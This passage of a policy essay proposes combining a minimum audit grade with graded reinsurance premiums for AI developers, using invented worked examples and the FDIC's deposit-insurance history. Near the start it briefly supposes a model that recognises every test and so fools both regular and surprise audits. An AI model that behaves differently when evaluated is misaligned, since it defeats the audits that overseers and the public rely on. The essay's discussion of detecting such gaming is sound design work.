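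The reinsurer can use surprise audits to estimate how much of a grade improvement is real. If a developer's grade rises by 10 points at the regular audit but by only 7 when a different team arrives unannounced, roughly 70 percent of the improvement is real, and the slope for that developer's audit should be about $5.6 million. The estimate will be too high if the same trick fools both teams, as would happen with a model that recognises every test.

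## Combining a minimum gate with graded prices

In its first years, a public reinsurer won't know how far to trust audit grades, so it may set premiums that fall far too little as grades rise. It can limit the damage by also requiring a low minimum grade, or floor, for public cover. Above the floor, a developer's premium keeps falling as its grade rises. American bank deposit insurance has combined a floor with graded prices since the early 1990s.

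### The hybrid in numbers

Developers A and B and their figures are invented. As before, reaching a given score costs B twice as much as it costs A, and each point cuts the expected public loss by $8 million a year. The table assumes an exact audit and that both developers stay in the scheme.

| Scheme (invented) | A's score | B's score | A's net gain, $m | B's net gain, $m | Total, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
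| Flat premium, no gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate at 60, flat premium | 60 | 60 | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| Slope of $8m a point, no floor | 80 | 40 | 320 | 160 | 480 |
| Slope of $4m a point, no floor | 40 | 20 | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| Floor of 50, slope of $8m | 80 | 50 | 320 | 150 | 470 |
| Floor of 50, slope of $4m | 50 | 50 | 275 | 150 | 425 |

With a slope of $8 million, the price brings A to 80 and the floor affects only B, which would have stopped at 40. B's ten extra points cost it $90 million and save the public $80 million, so the floor wastes $10 million a year. With a slope of $4 million, the floor lifts both developers and adds $65 million. The slope could easily be that low, for instance if insurers keep half the discount or the reinsurer doubts its auditors. The hybrid therefore protects the public when the grades are good enough to support only a weak price, with a small loss when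 they can support a full one.

In the last row the graded price has no effect, because both developers stop at the floor. A gate at 50 with a flat premium would gain the same $425 million, and the best gate, at 53, would gain $427 million. The hybrid therefore gains about as much as a good gate when the price is weak, and nearly as much as the best price when the price is set correctly.

A minimum gate does not protect against a price slope that is too steep. If a point actually saved the public only $4 million, a slope of $8 million per point would produce no net gain, and adding a floor of 50 would result in a loss of $50 million a year.

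### Why the floor can be lower than a gate

A gate alone has to motivate both the strong developer, A, and the weak one, B, so the best single threshold was 53, between B's best score of 40 and A's of 80. In a hybrid, the graded price motivates A. If the reinsurer were certain that the $8 million slope would work at full strength, it would need no floor above 40. If it thought full and half strength equally likely, the best floor would be 48, with an average net gain of $448 million.

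A lower floor is also easier to enforce. B must spend $250 million a year to reach 50, compared with $360 million to reach 60. With a slope of $8 million, B's combined premium and safety costs are $1,040 million without a floor and $1,050 million with a floor of 50, so the floor gives B little extra reason to leave.

Audit error lowers the best floor further, because developers aim above the floor to allow for the error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the slope is $8 million, and cover is worth $400 million a year net of the premium charged at the floor. With a floor of 50, B would aim for about 60 and the net gain would fall to about $440 million. With a floor of 40, B would aim for about 51 and the net gain would be about $467 million. A reinsurer that wants scores of at least 50 should therefore announce a floor of about 40.

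The graded price also limits the loss if the reinsurer waives the floor for political reasons. If it waives a pure gate at 60 for B, B stops making any effort and the net gain drops from $420 million to $300 million. If it waives the floor in a hybrid with an exact audit, B still responds to the price. B settles at 40 with the full slope, for a total gain of $480 million, or at 20 with half the slope, for a total gain of $395 million.

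### What the example leaves out

The net gain includes only losses in the public layer. Safety effort also prevents smaller losses that fall on retentions, private insurers and uninsured victims, so the true gains are probably larger and the optimal scores are probably higher.

The table also assumes that both developers join, but neither would do so voluntarily at premiums that cover expected losses. If the reinsurer cut premiums enough to attract B, the floor would add $10 million to the necessary cut. If B stayed out and made no effort, the hybrid would gain only the $320 million from A. Compulsory cover solves this, but a developer that fails the floor may then have to close, and the example doesn't include the value of its business. A start-up with little revenue might be unable to afford the floor.

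Gaming matters most, because the floor and the price rely on the same audit. A floor therefore helps when prices are weak but offers little protection against false grades. If B could buy fake points as cheaply as real ones, it would reach a floor of 50 with 25 of each, and the net gain would be $75 million instead of $150 million.

### A floor that regulators lowered

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has insured American bank deposits since 1934. For almost 60 years it charged every bank the same rate regardless of risk (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020, *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*). The main safeguard against reckless banks was supervision, which included minimum requirements for capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer do.

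Savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent them as mortgages, had a separate federal insurer. Around 1980, interest rates rose so high that these lenders paid depositors more than their old fixed-rate mortgages earned. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* counts 415 insolvent associations at the end of 1982, with $220 billion in assets. Their regulator responded by cutting the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982.

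It also relaxed the accounting. Associations could spread some losses over ten years and count more goodwill, an intangible asset recorded when one firm buys another for more than its net assets are worth. Goodwill rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up two-thirds of the capital the industry reported under its regulator's rules. Associations could thus meet a minimum capital requirement with almost no tangible capital.

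Economists call this forbearance, which means letting an institution keep operating even though it fails the standard. The regulator did so because closing the insolvent associations in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times the insurer's reserves, and because many officials expected the trouble to pass when interest rates fell. An article in the Cleveland Federal Reserve's Economic Commentary (1993) notes that rates did fall after 1982 and some associations recovered, but most of the troubled ones did not.

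The clean-up cost about $160 billion. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $25 billion, because it includes indirect costs and lenders that got into trouble later. But *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, finds that even the direct costs of closing failed associations late significantly exceeded reasonable estimates of the cost of closing them promptly. The industry's assets also nearly doubled, from $686 billion in 1982 to $1,349 billion in 1988, which greatly increased the insurer's exposure.

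Commercial banks did better. According to the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*, 2,826 of the banks it supervised received one of the two worst ratings between 1980 and 1994. Only 23 percent failed, and the rest survived or merged without FDIC money. These banks were mostly weak rather than insolvent, which explains part of the difference. Banks with the second-worst rating also generally shrank after examiners downgraded them, though their growth had typically slowed before that.

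The FDIC could also end a bank's insurance, and it began 394 proceedings to do so between 1980 and 1995. It used cease-and-desist orders, which left the bank insured, almost four times as often. The FDIC did use the threat of exclusion to supervise banks, but most of the pressure came from these orders.

### The 1991 law

Congress responded to the failures with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. An earlier article in Economic Commentary (1992) explains that the law forces regulators to intervene earlier and to close hopeless institutions promptly, at the least cost to the insurer. Under a system known as prompt corrective action, the law sorts banks into five categories by capital and sets steps for each. The table gives the thresholds that took effect in December 1992.

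| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of all assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 | 6 | 5 | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 | 4 | 4 | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8 | Below 4 | Below 4 | Must file a plan to restore capital and limit its growth |
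| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6 | Below 3 | Below 3 | Regulators must go further, for example by replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | Tangible equity of 2 or less | Regulators must normally close it within about 90 days |

Core capital is mostly shareholders' equity, and risk-weighting counts a safe asset such as a government bond for less than a business loan. A bank must meet the requirements for all three ratios to reach either of the top two categories. There are exceptions, such as a slightly lower leverage requirement for top-rated banks.

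The law is meant to solve the commitment problem by giving regulators less choice. A regulator who wants to be lenient can no longer quietly cut the minimum from 5 percent to 3, and must instead break a published rule or justify an exception. The steps also grow harsher as capital falls, so the regulator can start with a mild one well before closure.

### Nine prices and ten free years

The same law required the FDIC to charge banks according to risk. Its first graded premiums, from 1993, used a grid of nine cells based on a bank's capital group and its examiners' rating, from 1 (best) to 5. Each cell of the table shows the price per $100 of domestic deposits, followed by the share of banks in that cell that failed within five years. The failure rates cover 1985 to 2000. For the years before the grid existed, the FDIC worked out which cell each bank would have been in.

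| Capital group | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23¢; 0.8% | 26¢; 2.7% | 29¢; 6.8% |
| Adequately capitalized | 26¢; 2.0% | 29¢; 5.5% | 30¢; 14.4% |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 29¢; 2.3% | 30¢; 7.1% | 31¢; 28.8% |

Banks in the worst cell failed 37 times as often as banks in the best one, but their premium was only 35 percent higher. On $1 billion of deposits, that is $3.1 million a year instead of $2.3 million.

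The FDIC had practical reasons for charging weak banks so little extra. Its fund was depleted and most banks were in the best cell, so the lowest price had to be high to raise enough money. A large premium might also cause a weak bank to fail, which the FDIC was trying to avoid. Garnett and colleagues report that the FDIC saw the narrow range as a reasonable preliminary step.

In 1995 the FDIC's main insurance fund reached its legal target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits. A law passed in 1996 then barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks while the fund stayed at or above the target. For about ten years, some 95 percent of banks paid nothing for deposit insurance, and graded prices applied only to the rest. Shaffer criticized the change at the time in *Deposit Insurance Pricing*, arguing that the high premiums had been an overreaction to past losses and that the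 near-zero premiums were also an overreaction.

New banks benefited most. In 2005 the FDIC's chairman told Congress that more than 1,100 of them held $262 billion in deposits and had never paid a premium. Research for the FDIC found that young banks were more likely to fail than established ones.

An AI fund could run into the same trouble sooner. The public layer might go decades without a loss while its reserves grew, and lawmakers would ask why it was still charging premiums. The reinsurer could refund the surplus without changing the slope, as long as the refund didn't depend on the grade. With the full slope and a floor of 50, A's premium is $560 million and B's is $800 million. If each got $300 million back, A would still pay $240 million less than B.

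### The later reforms

In 2006, Congress let the FDIC charge every bank again. The FDIC merged the nine cells into four categories, grouping cells with similar failure rates, and for the first time varied the price among the best-rated banks. It then widened the range of prices in steps.

| Schedule | Best-rated banks, cents per $100 | All banks, cents per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 23 | 23–31 |
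| 1996 | 0 | 0–27 |
| 2007 | 5–7 | 5–43 |
| 2009 | 12–16 | 12–45 |
| 2016, established small banks | 3–16 | 3–30 |

The table leaves out adjustments for how a bank funds itself. The 2016 rates apply to most of a bank's liabilities, not just its domestic deposits, so price levels are not comparable across the whole table.

The FDIC had no good failure data when it designed the 2007 prices, because very few banks had failed in the years before. Instead, it estimated how likely a bank was to have its rating downgraded within a year, as a rough precursor to failure. After hundreds of banks failed, it built a new model that predicted failure directly. Garnett and colleagues report how well each method ranked small banks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On data from the end of 2006, the downgrade method scored 0.35 and the new one 0.70. By 2010 both scored above 0.9.

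The test overstates the new model's accuracy, because the FDIC had fitted the model to the same failures. The result is still discouraging for pricing AI risk from precursors, since the precursor-based grades worked worst just before the crisis, when an accurate warning would have been most useful.

Large banks rarely fail, so the FDIC couldn't build the same kind of model for them. For its 2011 prices, it had its own experts rank the large banks by risk, then chose the financial measures that best predicted that ranking over three years. An AI reinsurer would probably have to start with expert rankings too, but it would also lack a long series of accounts from which to choose its measures.

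### What the floor did and what the prices did

The capital categories and the first graded premiums took effect within weeks of each other, while the economy was recovering, so a simple comparison of bank failures before and after can't separate the effects of the three.

For ordinary commercial banks, the floor's mandatory steps may have added little. The symposium volume of FDIC's *History of the Eighties* reports that in most cases supervisors had restricted troubled banks earlier than prompt corrective action would have required. The floor probably helps mainly in the rarer cases where supervisors or politicians would rather wait, as they did with the savings and loans. Capital also gives a late warning, because banks record losses only after their loans have gone bad. Congress later ordered a review that looked at whether other financial indicators would help regulators, according to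 CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*.

From 1996 to 2006, most banks had to meet a minimum standard but paid no premium for deposit insurance. Few banks failed during most of that period, but hundreds failed from 2008. The FDIC had warned in 2001 that free insurance could encourage imprudent risks, but the housing crash was so large that many banks would have failed under any premium schedule. The period does show that even a well-enforced minimum can leave large differences in risk among the banks that meet it. Over the five years from 2007 to 2012, 4.6 percent of banks in the riskiest quarter of the best category failed, compared with 0.5 percent in the safest quarter.

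Those figures also show that the FDIC could at least roughly tell banks apart. But when it first used these distinctions in 2007, the riskiest banks in the best category paid at most 40 percent more than the safest.

The best evidence that banks respond to the price comes from 2011, when the FDIC began charging for nearly all of a bank's borrowing instead of just domestic deposits. Garnett and colleagues cite a Bank for International Settlements study that found American banks then relied less on volatile wholesale funding, meaning money borrowed from other institutions. American branches of foreign banks, which the change did not affect, made no such shift. Other new rules took effect around the same time, but the foreign branches are a useful comparison group. The study covers how banks fund themselves, not how often they fail.

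### How many grades

The FDIC's nine-cell grid had more cells than it needed. One cell held only 0.05 percent of banks on average. With eight AI developers, at least one of the nine cells would always be empty.

There is also a theoretical case for few grades. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, consider an honest certifier that wants to tell the public as much as possible, and firms that can choose whether to apply. In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If applying costs a firm as much as 0.4 points of reputation, the three main schemes work out as follows:

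- With exact grades, only firms above 0.8 apply. The public assumes that firms without a certificate average 0.4, so a firm of quality 0.7 would gain just 0.3 by proving its quality, less than it costs to apply.
- With a single pass mark at 0.5, the public assumes 0.75 for firms that pass and 0.25 for the rest. The gain of 0.5 now covers the cost, so every firm above 0.5 applies. The public's average squared error in judging quality falls by half, from 0.043 to 0.021.
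- With an honours scheme, firms from 0.4 to 0.8 get a plain pass and better ones get an exact grade. The error falls by half again, to 0.011.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen find that, in general, either pass-fail or honours grading is best when certification is voluntary. Among the real product labels they checked, only 5 of 174 voluntary ones used more than a few levels, while all five compulsory ones did.

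Coarse grades can also motivate effort. Harbaugh and Rasmusen summarize a 2010 paper by Dubey and Geanakoplos on students who care about status and differ in ability. Letter grades can get the most effort from these students by making them compete for a limited number of good grades. With exact marks, a strong student might beat a weak one by a single point without much work, but with letters the strong student may have to work for an A to stand out. A reinsurer shouldn't limit the number of top grades, however, because developers competing for them would have a reason to keep their safety methods to themselves.

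Goel and Thakor's *Information reliability and welfare* gives a third argument, based on credit rating agencies that want to please the companies they rate without misleading investors too badly. An agency with many grades to choose from can inflate a rating slightly, but when there are few grades, the smallest increase is a large one, which may be more than the agency is willing to give. Having few grades helps most when a company falls in the middle of a band, because near the upper edge a small exaggeration is still enough to raise its grade.

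Price bands make premiums jump at each boundary, so these arguments apply better to published grades than to premiums. The reinsurer could make premiums a linear function of the average score from two audits, and publish only whether a developer is below the floor, above it or among the best. If audits are compulsory, it has less need to keep the published grades coarse, because developers can't opt out.

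### Discounts, surcharges and newcomers

A base premium of $800 million at a grade of 50, with $8 million off for each further point, produces the same bills as a base of $400 million at a grade of 100, with $8 million added for each point below that. The two versions differ when a developer has no grade yet. Under the discount version it pays $800 million until it passes an audit, and under the surcharge version it pays $400 million until an audit finds something wrong.

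In 1993 the FDIC treated new banks as well capitalized for their first payment, reasoning that it had just examined their applications. In 2007 it began charging new banks in the best category that category's highest rate for their first five years. An AI scheme is safer if developers have to earn discounts with evidence, because a new developer might have a very capable model and no safety record.

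Discounts reduce premium revenue. In 1993 the FDIC asked for comments on a class with lower premiums for the very safest banks. Most of the 108 letters it received supported the idea, but the writers disagreed about who should qualify. The FDIC would also have had to charge weaker banks more to make up the lost revenue, so it dropped the plan.

### Grading the retention or the limit

A reinsurer could also leave the premium alone and give developers with better grades a lower retention, but the reduction would have to be very large to matter. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of a loss that uses up its retention. For one audit point to be worth $8 million a year, it would have to lower the retention by $400 million. The 30 points between A and a developer at the floor would then require a $12 billion difference in retention.

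Retentions are more useful for getting developers to reveal what they know. The reinsurer could offer any developer $60 million off its premium for accepting an extra $2 billion of retention. A developer gains by accepting only if it thinks the chance of such a loss is below 3 percent a year, so the reinsurer can learn something from its choice that the auditors may have missed. The offer works only for a developer that could pay the $2 billion, since a judgment-proof one would take the discount even if it thought the loss was more likely.

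The reinsurer could also use the developer's audit grade to set its share of losses above the retention. If a developer paid 5 percent of those losses, a safeguard that cut a $50 billion disaster to $20 billion would save the developer $1.5 billion instead of nothing. A low grade could raise the share to 10 percent, again subject to what the developer can pay.

Tying the coverage limit to the audit grade would leave the largest losses uncovered, and the government would probably pay them anyway. A better design would use the grade to determine how much new business the reinsurance covers. A developer just above the minimum grade would keep full cover for its existing models but couldn't add more powerful ones until its grade improved, much as an undercapitalized bank can't expand freely.

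### Time to repair, appeals and publication

The deposit insurance record supports giving a failing developer time to recover, on strict terms. Three in four troubled commercial banks survived without FDIC money, and they generally shrank while they recovered. Regulators also gave the savings and loans time, but let them grow. A developer that falls below the floor should therefore stop releasing more capable models and lose its discount on the first day of the repair period.

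The period also has to be short. The FDIC's formal orders against troubled banks generally arrived at least six to nine months after the examination that prompted them. In that time, at the pace Trout and colleagues report, AI agents would progress to tasks three to five times as long. A law could set out the steps in advance, as the 1991 law did, so they begin without a new order.

A developer keeps its cover while it appeals its premium. The appeal should deal with facts, such as whether an alarm was off, and leave the weights for a regular review. The FDIC used some judgment in setting large banks' premiums but capped these adjustments at half a cent per $100, later one cent. From 2006 to 2008 it adjusted premiums for between 2 and 16 banks a quarter. In the third quarter of 2008, 14 of the 16 adjustments were increases. An AI appeals body should likewise be able to move a premium in either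 direction, so that developers who appeal risk an increase.

The FDIC keeps each bank's risk classification confidential but publishes a spreadsheet that lets any bank calculate its own rate. An AI reinsurer could similarly publish its formula, and release broad public grades for a year or two before they affect premiums. This would show developers what counts and give the reinsurer a baseline. If grades rose by 10 points once they affected premiums, but grades from blind repeat audits rose by only 3, the other 7 points would probably be due to gaming or generous marking. Developers would gain nothing by deliberately starting with a low grade, provided later premiums depended on the grade itself rather than on improvement.

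### A staged version

The reinsurer can phase in the graded prices as evidence for the grades builds up. The figures below again assume compulsory cover, an exact audit and a base premium of $800 million.

| Stage (invented figures) | Credit above a floor of 50 | Scores (A, B) | Net gain, $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gate with unpriced grades | None | 50, 50 | 425 |
| 2. Small capped credits | $6m a point, up to $60m | 60, 50 | 450 |
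| 3. Wider credits | $8m a point, up to $240m | 80, 50 | 470 |

A small credit should be concentrated on a short range of points just above the floor. Raising its score from 50 to 51 costs A about $5 million, so A would not respond to a $60 million credit spread evenly over the 50 points above the floor, which pays only $1.2 million a point. If the same credit paid $6 million a point over the first 10 points, A would raise its score to 60.

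Before moving from the first stage to the second, the reinsurer could require a reliability of about 0.75 in blind repeat audits, since $6 million is three-quarters of the full slope. It could also require auditors to find most planted faults. Neither test depends on accidents occurring, so the first stage could last about two years. With only eight developers, the reliability estimate would be rough, so the reinsurer would also have to compare individual audit items.

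The move to the third stage should depend on whether better grades mean greater safety. Surprise audits should confirm at least nine-tenths of any improvement in grades, and developers with better grades should have fewer precursors per high-risk test. If the difference in precursors were fourfold, detecting it by comparing two groups of four developers would take a little over two years. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database and classify incidents in a standard way, which would make that comparison possible.

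Staged pricing can also stall. The FDIC called its narrow range of prices preliminary in 1993, but it charged all its best-rated banks the same rate until 2007. A statute could require the reinsurer to either move to the next stage by a fixed date or publish the test results that prevented it. The statute should also require credits to shrink again if audits get worse, for example because auditors agree less or a new type of model has made the old tests useless.

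### Objections

The floor and the price can share one audit, which is the most expensive part of the hybrid. Each still adds disputes and staff, and critics might say the hybrid is too complex for a scheme with eight customers. Deposit insurance became simpler in one respect as its pricing became more precise. The FDIC abandoned categories for large banks in 2011 and for established small banks in 2016, and calculated a rate for each bank instead.

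A developer whose audit score falls from 52 to 48 loses its discount and also faces the consequences of failing the floor. Points near 50 therefore matter far more than others, so auditors are most tempted to nudge scores there. The FDIC dealt with a similar problem by charging its weakest banks much less than their risk warranted, which meant safer banks paid more. For AI, it seems better to keep the price slope steady through the floor and make the first steps below it mild, such as a repair plan and a freeze on new releases. The same problem is a reason to keep the floor low, where few developers will be close to it.

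Lobbying over weights is probably the most serious objection, since a small change could be worth tens of millions of dollars to one developer. A fixed review every two years would at least limit how often the weights are fought over. The formula should leave out the number of incidents a developer reports, so that it doesn't reward underreporting. The FDIC left the reserves that banks set aside for bad loans out of its 2007 model for the same reason, because it didn't want to reward banks for setting aside too little. Lobbyists can also attack the floor, but a single published number is harder to change quietly than one of fifty weights.

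Developers may also treat the floor as the target. In the example, this happens only when the price gives them too little incentive to exceed the floor, and A would then have stopped at 40 even without one. Real companies may be less calculating, and a safety team that has met the official minimum may find it harder to win a larger budget. In banking, 95 percent of institutions were in the best cell during the free decade, when the premium did not reward them for going further. Most would probably have been there anyway in good economic times, so this is weak evidence that the threshold held them back.

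A developer could also reach the floor while leaving one area badly exposed. In the earlier audit, B's grade of 40 was a weighted average of five areas, with the security of model weights counting for 30 percent and monitoring for 20 percent. B could reach 50 by raising only its security score, from 50 to 84, and leaving its monitoring score at 30. The 1991 capital rules avoid this by making a bank meet every ratio separately. An AI floor could likewise set a minimum in each area, though developers and their auditors would then have more thresholds to argue about.
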